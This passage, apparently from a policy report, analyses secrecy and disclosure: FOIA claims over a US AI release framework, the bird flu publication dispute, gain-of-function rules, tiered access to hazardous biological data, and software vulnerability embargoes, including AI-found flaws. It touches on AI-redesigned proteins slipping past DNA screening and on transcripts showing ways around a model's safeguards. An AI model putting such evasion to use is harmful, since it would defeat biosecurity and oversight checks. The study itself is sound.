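Under Exemption 1, the government claims that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That wording matches neither of the higher classification levels in the 2009 order, which require "serious" or "exceptionally grave" damage. A judge will probably want to know which level applies, who classified the framework and when. Protect Democracy had argued that the framework appeared to be unclassified, given the official's remark and that companies had seen it.

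The official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the framework later. The 2009 order allows an agency to classify a record after receiving a request for it, but only document by document and with a senior official's personal involvement. The government would then have to explain why a text it had discussed with companies in August had become dangerous to release by October. The official's remark may not carry much weight in court, because judges in Washington normally treat classified information as public only if an official disclosure matches it closely. This official was anonymous and did not describe the framework's contents.

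The government's argument for withholding the framework under Exemption 3 looks weaker. It relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. The framework is a set of procedures that the government wrote for companies. It might quote a company's security information, but that would justify removing a passage, not withholding all seven pages. A list of approved customers is not obviously information about a cyber threat either.

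The government also uses Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information, to withhold the names of the trusted partners. It says the names came from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. This is a more natural use of the exemption, since a rival could use a customer list to win business. Withholding the names may also improve security, because a thief who wanted an unreleased model could use them to look for the partner with the weakest defences.

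But the messages record a government decision as well as a company's customers. If officials approved some partners and rejected others, the names could show whether they favoured political allies. Protect Democracy raises this possibility but offers no evidence that it happened. Releasing the selection criteria, or the number and types of partners, would allow a partial check without identifying every customer. The index includes neither, because the government claims that it cannot release any part of the 60 pages separately.

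Exemption 5 protects some internal government communications. The government claims three privileges under it, covering communications with the president and close advisers, internal deliberations, and legal advice. The deliberative privilege protects discussion before a decision, but not the resulting policy. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a separate request and told The Daily Signal that final agency decisions "like this are textbook public records". He is probably right about the deliberative privilege if the framework was final on 31 July. If it was still a draft, as Fortune described it, the government has a better argument, at least for that version.

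Hammond's further claim that the agencies have no executive privilege is too strong. The privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents, and agencies have claimed it in records cases. In a similar dispute in 2013, a federal judge in Washington rejected the claim and ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, because the government had circulated it well beyond the president's close advisers. The judge also criticised the government for governing by secret law. The AI framework has circulated more widely than that directive, since private companies have seen it. However, the ruling doesn't bind other judges and did not involve classified information.

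The draft executive order is a stronger case for Exemption 5, because it predates the final order and includes discussion of legal questions with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Surprisingly, the government identified this draft as the record that covers the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, so the public still has no final document explaining that authority. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, asserts that the framework has no legal authority. The complaint makes the safer claim that the government has not identified any.

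The public interest would not decide any of these four claims. Becker's need to write compatible legislation may persuade a judge to hurry the agencies, but US law does not let the judge weigh that need against a valid claim under Exemption 1, 3 or 4. A strong need can override the privilege for deliberations in ordinary litigation, but not in a records case.

### What happens when exemptions overlap

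The government claims three exemptions for the framework, and Protect Democracy has to defeat all three for every passage it wants. If it had an even chance against each exemption and the outcomes were independent, its chance of winning the whole document would be one in eight. In practice the outcomes are not independent, because a judge who distrusts one of the government's explanations may distrust the others, but each exemption still makes Protect Democracy's task harder.

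When the government claims more than one exemption for the same material, it can also win on whichever is easiest to prove. Exemption 3 has no foreseeable-harm requirement, and judges defer heavily to the government's predictions of harm under Exemption 1. If either exemption covers the whole framework, a court need not decide whether the framework was final or whether showing it to companies ended its confidentiality. The court may then never rule on a doubtful claim, and the agency can make it again in the next case.

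In March 2026, a court in Washington found the Central Intelligence Agency largely justified in withholding records under six exemptions, FOIA Advisor reports. The case, *Leopold v. Central Intelligence Agency*, concerned how the agency investigates misconduct by its own staff. The ruling doesn't show that citing many exemptions helped the agency, since each claim may have been sound.

Citing more exemptions does not help an agency that supports them all with the same poor explanation. According to the Department of Justice, the court in the 2025 case against the Office of the Director of National Intelligence held that the same conclusory statements could support neither Exemption 1 nor Exemption 3.

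Agencies have fair reasons to list every exemption that might apply. The federal appeals court in Washington generally requires them to raise all their exemptions in the trial court, and an agency that holds one back may lose it. A single document can also contain several kinds of sensitive information, such as a classified threshold on one page and a company's secrets on another.

That second reason supports assigning exemptions to individual passages. When an agency redacts a page, the Freedom of Information Act requires it to mark the exemption beside each deletion where technically feasible, so a requester can see that one paragraph is classified and the next is legal advice. When an agency withholds a whole document, the requester may get only a list of exemptions for the entire document, in this case seven pages. A judge could require the government to say which exemption covers each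 paragraph of the framework. That would make it easier to separate the procedures Protect Democracy wants from the classified thresholds it does not want.

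## Reviewing dangerous biology papers before publication

Much research on dangerous pathogens is done at universities with government money and published in scientific journals. The US government rarely classifies it. Since 1985, official US policy has allowed unclassified research of this kind to be published freely, but journals, advisers and funding agencies later added case-by-case review. A dispute over two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012 showed that the reviewers had little legal power and that it was hard to share the details with only some scientists.

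### Classified or unrestricted

The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189, states that the results of federally funded "fundamental research" should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. If national security requires control, agencies should use classification, and they should decide whether it is needed before awarding a grant.

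The Reagan administration worried about Soviet bloc countries acquiring American technology. But a National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to this leakage, and the directive relied on that finding.

The directive makes an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Those statutes include export-control law, which later caused most of the trouble over bird flu research. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article from the time of the directive, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole.

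Neither classification nor unrestricted publication is a good fit for a paper that is useful to thousands of scientists but dangerous in the hands of a few people. To address this, a group of journal editors, including those of *Nature* and *Science*, published a joint statement in February 2003 accepting that an editor might sometimes have to modify or refuse a paper because the potential harm outweighed the benefit to society. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) notes that the editors developed this policy while the government was considering rules of its own.

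The editors' review combines a harm test and a public interest test, but it is voluntary. An author refused by one journal can try another, perhaps abroad, or post the paper online. The Department of Health and Human Services has no authority over publishers and once failed to talk a journal out of printing a paper that raised security concerns.

The government could also ask for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. In 2005 the board reviewed two papers on reconstructing the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic and concluded that scientists should be free to read them.

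### Two bird flu papers

H5N1 influenza spreads easily among birds but rarely between people. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases, 364 of them fatal. Nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread through the air between mammals, so the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid two groups to find out.

Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin combined part of an H5N1 virus with the virus that caused the 2009 pandemic. The hybrid spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. It did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam worked with H5N1 itself and found that five genetic changes were enough for it to spread through the air between ferrets. Each of the five had already appeared in nature,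 though not all in the same virus.

Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH did not realise the results could be misused until the scientists submitted their papers, although it had funded both projects.

The NSABB reviewed the papers that autumn and, for the first time, recommended that journals publish the conclusions but remove the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials who needed the details would get them through a secure system, which the government would have to build. In public-records terms, the board proposed redaction for the public and tiered access for specialists.

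The editors of both journals were willing to consider this only if the system existed. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported the frustration of a researcher named Steinbruner. His team had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need such a system, but the government had not built one.

### Why the details could not go to some people only

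Export law was the most awkward obstacle. The United States restricts exports of technology and information that could help make weapons, but exempts fundamental research. Alice Gast, who had co-chaired an expert panel on the subject, explained in WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) that the exemption lasts only while scientists share their results openly. When the two groups reluctantly agreed to limit distribution, they lost the exemption. The board's foreign experts then needed export licences to read the revised papers, and could read them only in paper copies they had to return.

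Redaction could also have disrupted the supply of virus samples, which influenza researchers get from countries with H5N1 outbreaks. An international agreement, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, links access to those samples with sharing the benefits of the research. A WHO meeting in February 2012 recommended publishing both papers in full, partly because the countries supplying samples might see secrecy as a breach of the agreement and stop sending them.

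Limiting access to selected readers would also have required someone to choose the recipients, store the details and punish anyone who passed them on. *Nature*'s editors later ruled out such limits for any paper.

Accounts differ on what officials told the board when it met again in March. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that officials had said selective sharing "wouldn't be possible". The board's later draft report, NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), records only that the government had not yet found a mechanism for it and was still looking. On either account, the board had to choose between full publication and none.

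### The votes of March 2012

On 29 and 30 March the board considered revised versions of both papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

The majority concluded that the papers would not immediately enable misuse, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier had clarified that ferrets died only when researchers put the virus directly into their noses or windpipes. Members also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and they worried that US secrecy would damage international cooperation.

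The six dissenters read the same manuscript and found Fouchier's data "immediately and directly enabling". They thought his modified viruses did spread through the air and seemed as harmful as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits, since existing surveillance could not detect a newly transmissible strain before it spread.

The board said it changed its mind because of new information, including a classified security briefing, but that explanation is probably incomplete. In an NPR report carried by WRVO, Nell Greenfieldboyce called the lack of a middle option "one big reason" why publishing everything came to seem important. Some members who voted to publish may therefore still have preferred redaction, so the vote is weak evidence that the details were safe. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to NIH that the review was flawed. According to CTV News, he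 warned that the board had "kicked the can down the road", because Fouchier had told the meeting about a further mutation that made the work easier.

### An export licence for a manuscript

Fouchier still could not publish. According to a presentation released by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, the American debate had surprised the Dutch government, and an export licence seemed to be the only tool it had. European export rules, like American ones, exempt basic scientific research. Fouchier argued that this exemption covered the paper, but the government disagreed. It also had to act before he formally submitted the revised version, because *Science* would then have had a constitutional right in the United States to print it.

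Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that he risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He applied under protest, the government granted the licence in April 2012, and both papers had appeared by the end of June.

The Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway to challenge the need for a licence. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled that the government had been right to demand one. An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015 because Erasmus already had its licence and so had no reason to sue.

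The Dutch government held that the process had vindicated its approach. But Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher interviewed for Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), thought the annulment might count in Fouchier's favour because it also removed the only judgment supporting the requirement. He added that, in practice, most people assumed scientists still needed a licence.

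The appeals court never decided whether the work was fundamental research, so neither side had proved its main point. Fouchier had weakened the argument that it was fundamental by describing it at other times as a way to find vaccines. Export rules are also poorly suited to protecting information. On van der Bruggen's reading, an article in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, although anyone abroad could read it within minutes. Fouchier had also already described the main results aloud in Malta.

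### A list of 15 agents

The board had long argued that reviewers should look for danger early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready to print. On 28 March 2012, the day before its second meeting began, the government issued a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning research that others could directly misapply to do serious harm. The policy worked in three steps:

1. A funding agency checked whether a project used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and involved one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more harmful.
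2. If so, the agency judged whether the results could reasonably be expected to pose a significant threat if someone misapplied them.
3. For projects that met this standard, the agency weighed risks and benefits and agreed a plan with the scientists. The plan might change the experiment or decide in advance how to publish it. If no plan was good enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop paying for it.

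Using a listed agent therefore led to a review but did not decide its outcome. NIH's first review found 785 projects that used listed agents and judged only 10 of them to be of concern, seven of which involved influenza. A categorical rule against publishing work on those agents would also have blocked publication of work from the other 775 projects. Using the list first also meant NIH did not have to assess every biology project it funded.

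Those figures don't measure how much dangerous work the list left out. In the best-known example, from 2001, researchers working on pest control altered mousepox virus in a way that unexpectedly left vaccinated mice unprotected. Mousepox does not infect people, but scientists feared that a similar change could defeat the smallpox vaccine. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a policy that starts from a list of agents might never have triggered a review of the experiment. The policy would probably also miss advances in engineering, such as better ways to turn a liquid into a fine spray, and it did not apply to privately funded research.

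A weakness of the step that requires judgement is that experts disagree. In its November 2012 draft, the board proposed four questions for deciding whether to restrict an H5N1 paper: whether the work made a virus substantially more dangerous, whether harm could come soon, whether vaccines and drugs were inadequate, and whether someone could misuse the paper with little extra knowledge or equipment. The board conceded that the answers would be "informed but subjective judgments", and gave its own 12 to 6 split as the example.

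Early review also creates an export-control problem. If a grant lets the government review papers for security reasons before publication, the work no longer counts as fundamental research under export rules, so a foreign student in the laboratory may need a licence to work on it. Some universities refuse grants with this condition.

### From listed agents to feared outcomes

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a replacement policy with a longer list of agents and a separate category for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Both the university and a government department would review research in that category. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of the earlier rules, gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky projects.

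The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 rules. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear which rules applied in the interim, which lasted more than a year.

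The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026. It drops the list of agents and covers work on any biological agent if that work could lead to one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist a vaccine, and could also cause "significant negative societal consequences".

| Policy | What brings a project under review | What happens next |
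|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A listed agent and one of seven kinds of experiment | The agency judges the danger and agrees a plan |
| 2024 | A longer list of agents and outcomes, or pandemic potential | The university reviews the project, and a department also reviews the second group |
| 2026 | Any agent, if one of seven outcomes and serious consequences are possible | No federal money if the risk is substantial; otherwise an independent body reviews the project |

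Deciding whether a project falls under this apparently categorical ban takes considerable judgement. Reviewers have to estimate the likelihood and severity of a bad outcome and, under a footnote, weigh the possible benefits for vaccines and other countermeasures. Weighing harm against benefit is therefore part of deciding whether a project belongs to the banned class. Once a project is in that class, reviewers cannot exempt it on further public-interest grounds.

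The new test would handle the mousepox experiment better. Defeating a vaccine is one of the seven outcomes, and an "information hazard" can count as a serious consequence. A scientist who unexpectedly gets such a result must stop and report it within 24 hours if it may meet the definition. But everyone applying for federal life-science money must now state in writing whether the work qualifies, under threat of losing funding for up to five years, which gives nervous applicants good reason to avoid borderline work.

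The policy already shows some signs of overreach. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who favours strict controls, expects that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected in a statement, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that shutting down such broadly defined categories of research would impede the country's response to infectious disease.

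Agencies were due to send guidance to research institutions by mid-November 2026. The 2025 suspension continues until that guidance and the independent review body are both in place.

The policy focuses on stopping experiments and leaves publication largely to the journals. Editors "could consider" stricter review for risky manuscripts, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. The independent body will report on its recommendations each year but omit anything that might compromise security, so Lipsitch's complaint about the 2024 policy may well apply to this one.

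### AI-designed proteins and graded data

Computer work mostly falls outside the 2026 policy. Scientists may use federal money to build AI models that design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The policy applies once they propose to make one of the designs in the laboratory. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor the field. Exempting computer work spares a lot of harmless software, but a dangerous design is itself information, and the policy gives scientists no guidance on whether to publish one.

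Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for sequences from known toxins and viruses. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, used freely available AI tools to redesign proteins of concern on a computer, changing their sequences in ways that might keep them working. The screening software often missed the redesigned versions. The team worked with the software's suppliers on fixes before publishing, and the improved tools caught about 97% of the designs predicted to be most likely to work, though nobody made the proteins to test those predictions.

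The paper is open to everyone, but the redesigned sequences and some of the code are not. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds them in tiers by hazard. Scientists apply to IBBIS, which checks who they are and what they want the material for, and approved applicants sign a usage agreement. Microsoft funded the service with an endowment, and IBBIS can release material once it is no longer dangerous.

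This is close to what the NSABB wanted in 2011. It was easier to arrange because the authors planned it before publication, the journal agreed, and the team did not depend on virus samples from other countries. A rival laboratory can check the results if IBBIS approves its application. Public-records law does not bind a private nonprofit like IBBIS, so a rejected applicant has no right of appeal under that law and depends on the fairness of IBBIS's own process.

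In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in early 2026, Pannu and colleagues propose applying the same idea to data used to train biological AI models. Their "Biosecurity Data Levels" are modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay open. The strictest controls would cover data that link changes in a pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads, because a model trained on them could learn to design those traits.

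Grading works best for unpublished data, since restricting a file does little once copies have spread. Grades are also categories, so they could fail in the same way as the list of 15 agents. A harmless dataset might get a high grade because of the virus it concerns, while two datasets with low grades might be dangerous together. If grades were used only to decide who must review the data before release, a reviewer could correct the first error. The second would be harder to catch, because neither dataset would reach a reviewer.

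Officials could handle the 12 pages of transcripts in the imaginary evaluation report in a similar way. They could use a list of pathogens and techniques to pick out the answers a specialist should judge, so the specialist wouldn't have to read every transcript. The list would probably miss the 5 pages on weaknesses in the model's safeguards, because a trick for getting past a safeguard need not mention biology. The sceptical biologist could apply to a body like IBBIS to read the withheld transcripts. The member of Parliament would have a weaker claim under rules written for scientists, and would have to rely on what the biologist was allowed to say afterwards.

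## Deadlines and embargoes in software vulnerability disclosure

A software vulnerability loses most of its danger once users install a fix, so people who find one can place it under a temporary embargo. A method for making a biological virus spread more easily, by contrast, stays dangerous for as long as it works. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder privately tells the software's maker, the maker writes a fix, and one or both then publish the details. Deciding what to do is hard when the fix is late.

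### From private report to public notice

A finder who gets no answer from the maker can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that the centre checks the report, decides whether to take the case and tries to contact the maker. CERT/CC typically shows the maker and the finder a draft notice one or two weeks before publication.

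CERT/CC also uses tiered access during the embargo. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets it share the details with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, and with operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk.

Publishing a vulnerability's details shows users that an update is urgent and lets other researchers check whether the fix works. It also helps attackers break into the computers of people who haven't updated.

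### Deadlines that apply with or without a fix

In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the software's maker had a fix. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Government Technology that waiting 45 days would help attackers, who "don't need 45 days". He conceded that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both sides.

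The 45-day rule is still in force. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It negotiates with makers and does not promise to publish every report. It publishes unfixed flaws partly because, in its experience, researchers who see no prospect of responsible publication often release the details themselves to force the maker to act.

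Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, leaves less room for negotiation. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a deadline of 90 days, which will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The team publishes on the last day even if there is no fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is 7 days. The team will publish early if the maker asks or if someone else has already released the details, and it can delay publication to prevent harm on a very large scale. It has granted such exceptions five times in 12 years and records them publicly.

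A deadline like this is a categorical rule that favours eventual release. Every flaw stays secret until the deadline and then becomes public, and nobody has to justify the secrecy or the release by showing what harm or good publication would do. A maker can't prolong the secrecy by arguing that its own flaw is unusually dangerous, as a slow maker would always be tempted to do.

Project Zero's previous policy required more judgement. Makers that fixed a flaw within 90 days got another 30 days of secrecy to give users time to update, so the team had to agree with each maker on whether the flaw was really fixed. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that these negotiations were becoming unmanageable. The extra 30 days had also lost their purpose, because attackers with AI tools can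 work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately.

Silvanovich also rejects setting the deadline by severity, because severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. This argument is incomplete, since the expected harm depends on both. Another reason not to base deadlines on severity is that people often disagree about it. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, cites a comparison in which Anthropic's Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

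Within about a week of reporting a flaw, and before the deadline, the team publishes the maker's name, the product and the date of the report, but no technical details. Willis (2025) introduced this practice so that companies building on another firm's product would know to expect a fix.

AI developers that look for flaws in other people's software have chosen different disclosure rules. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* currently sets a deadline of 90 days. For reports made on or after 1 January 2027, the deadline will be 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. The software's maker can ask for another 14 days if it is making progress. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict timeline and usually requires the maker's consent. OpenAI decides case by case whether to publish without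 consent, for example when attackers are using the flaw or the maker has not acted diligently.

### Flaws that US agencies may keep

Intelligence agencies, the military and the police use unfixed flaws to get into other people's devices, and they usually lose that ability once the maker learns of the flaw. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from a 2010 policy, to decide whether to tell the maker. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get a redacted copy of that policy. The White House published a new charter for the process in November 2017.

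Under the charter, an agency that learns of a flaw not publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which alerts the other agencies. Any agency with an interest argues for telling the maker or for keeping the flaw secret. A board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it cannot. The board's members all come from the government, with no seats for companies or the public. They represent the Central Intelligence Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office and seven departments: Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy.

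The board considers how widely people use the product, how easily an attacker could find and exploit the flaw, how much damage that would do, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs those factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations, and also considers the effects on US companies and foreign relations. If it keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision each year. This process resembles the UK's public interest test, except that no outsider can appeal and the product's maker does not know that the board made a decision.

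Some flaws never reach the board. In 2016 the FBI paid someone to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers but did not buy the technical details, so it had nothing to submit. The charter also exempts flaws that an agency has agreed with a partner to keep secret.

The worst known outcome of keeping a flaw secret came before the charter. *The Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and had warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a fix that March. Two months later, attackers used the stolen tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and many other organisations that had not installed the update.

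The published figures are too incomplete to judge the process. In 2015 the NSA said that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that completed its internal review, but it did not give the total or say how long it had used the flaws before disclosing them. In early 2025 Senator Ron Wyden's office released an official report showing that agencies had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which they had first reviewed in earlier years. The report omitted the number of flaws they kept secret. An attacker could learn almost nothing about any particular flaw from that number, so it is hard to see why it should be secret.

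### Do deadlines work, and do secrets last?

The best evidence that publication speeds up fixes comes from Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang's *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). Using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities, they estimated that the chance of a fix at any given moment rose to nearly two and a half times its earlier level once a flaw became public. People do not publish flaws at random, so some of the difference may come from which flaws they chose to publish and when. The estimate also measures the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline is meant to prompt a fix before publication.

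Project Zero's record is consistent with deadlines working. According to Security Magazine, by January 2020 makers were taking 90 days or less to fix 97.7% of the vulnerabilities it reported. But there is no comparison group, and many of the makers are large companies with full-time security staff.

Fixes can also inform attackers, and they did so long before attackers had AI to help them. In a separate 2006 study of attack data, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that releasing a fix for a previously secret flaw led to a spike in attacks, which then declined.

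The value of secrecy depends on how soon someone else finds the same flaw, and the two main estimates, both from 2017, differ widely. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (RAND Corporation), Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 flaws for which a private group had built working attacks between 2002 and 2016. The attacks and the flaws behind them lasted an average of 6.9 years. Outsiders publicly revealed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year, and less than 1% within 90 days.

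Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They estimated that between 15% and 20% of flaws are reported by more than one person within a year. For Android alone, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

The difference is partly due to the data available to each study. A group that builds attacks has reason to choose flaws that others will miss, and the RAND study could not count flaws that another government had found and kept secret. Herr and colleagues looked at popular products that many researchers search with similar tools. The RAND rate is therefore probably too low for ordinary flaws, while the Android rate may be too high for obscure software. Both estimates predate the AI tools that made searching easy.

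### Europe's duty to report within 24 hours

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of products with digital elements to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product. They must send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another remedy. These reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Makers must also inform affected users, but they do not have to publish the technical details.

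The national team must normally pass the report on without delay to its counterparts in countries where the product is available. It may wait on justified cybersecurity grounds, for instance while the finder and the maker are still coordinating disclosure, but only for as long as strictly necessary. In particularly exceptional cases, ENISA at first receives only an outline. This can happen when attackers have used the flaw in a single country, when sharing the details would harm that country's essential interests, or when sharing would itself create an imminent high risk.

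The duty to report is therefore categorical, while decisions to delay sharing the reports further are made case by case. This division is reasonable because a European collection of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for thieves. But the exception for essential interests should be monitored, because a government that wanted to use a flaw itself would also want to keep it from its neighbours.

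### More flaws than maintainers can fix

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to search for flaws in important software. By 22 May the company had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of fixes for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known fix had doubled to 12%, but the number without one had grown from 1,499 to 4,458. Not all of the reported flaws will be real, since Anthropic sent many to maintainers without an outside check.

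A lower figure has had more attention. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, had counted 217 fixes. That is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. KIberblick points out that the higher figure includes every fix that maintainers have released, even if they never replied to the report.

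The two rediscovery studies imply very different risks for this backlog. If 4,458 flaws stayed secret for 90 days, outsiders would publicly reveal fewer than 45 of them at the RAND rate, but would find about 890 at the Android rate. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) suggests that the higher rate may now be more accurate. Between September and November, ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670, or 23% of all entries, which Garrity attributes to other people finding the flaws first. But a duplicate could also be a flaw that Claude reported twice, and the sudden jump may partly reflect a change in record-keeping.

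The maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to sort real flaws from mistaken reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Of those, nineteen were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Since 26 October, according to KIberblick, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. This in effect abolishes the embargo for those flaws, so maintainers have to handle only the serious ones in private.

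Anthropic is shortening its deadlines despite this backlog. IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026) reports the company's reasoning that the old 90-day limit was based on the assumption that flaws would stay private for a long time and that different researchers would rarely find the same one. Serious flaws already past that limit get another 30 days, and Anthropic plans to start publishing those still unfixed in January 2027. Anthropic enforces its own deadlines and hasn't always met them. In June, VulnCheck found ten flaws that had passed the 90-day limit without being published.

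Anthropic's ledger at least makes such lapses visible. For each flaw, it shows a hash, a short code computed from the details, before the details are public. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw, but anyone can later check that the published details produce the same hash, which proves that nobody has changed them in the meantime. The hash doesn't prove that the finding was correct, or that Anthropic will ever publish it.

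### The PHP leak

An embargo of a few days can fail too, if enough people know the secret. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, planned to release fixes for two critical flaws on a Thursday. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes how word got out two days early through an anonymous post and screenshots of a tool for exploiting the flaws. The security company watchTowr then confirmed that the flaws were real, and the maintainers released the fixes on the Wednesday.

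Chainguard, a company that supplies secure versions of open-source software, shipped the fixes to its customers before the embargo ended. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, justified this by citing reports that attacks had begun, but Barnes argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026) that those reports do not hold up. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), which uses data from decoy servers, instead dates the earliest suspicious request to the day of the leak, about 16 hours before the fix. If Arghire's date is right, some attackers already knew about the flaws while the embargo was still hiding them from defenders.

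Daubois found that the rumours from the leak were right about the flaw's severity but wrong about most of the details people needed to protect themselves. Those spreading the rumours kept recommending one setting as a fix and never mentioned the measure that would really have helped. Once the public knows that a serious flaw exists, the holder of the information should probably release the defensive advice at once, even if it still withholds the method of attack.

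Ferreira (2026) reported in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small group of maintainers had known about the PHP bug for two years. If they had recognised it as a security flaw and a 90-day disclosure deadline had applied, it would have become public in early 2025 at the latest, before current AI tools could help anyone exploit it.

### When an AI model has the flaw

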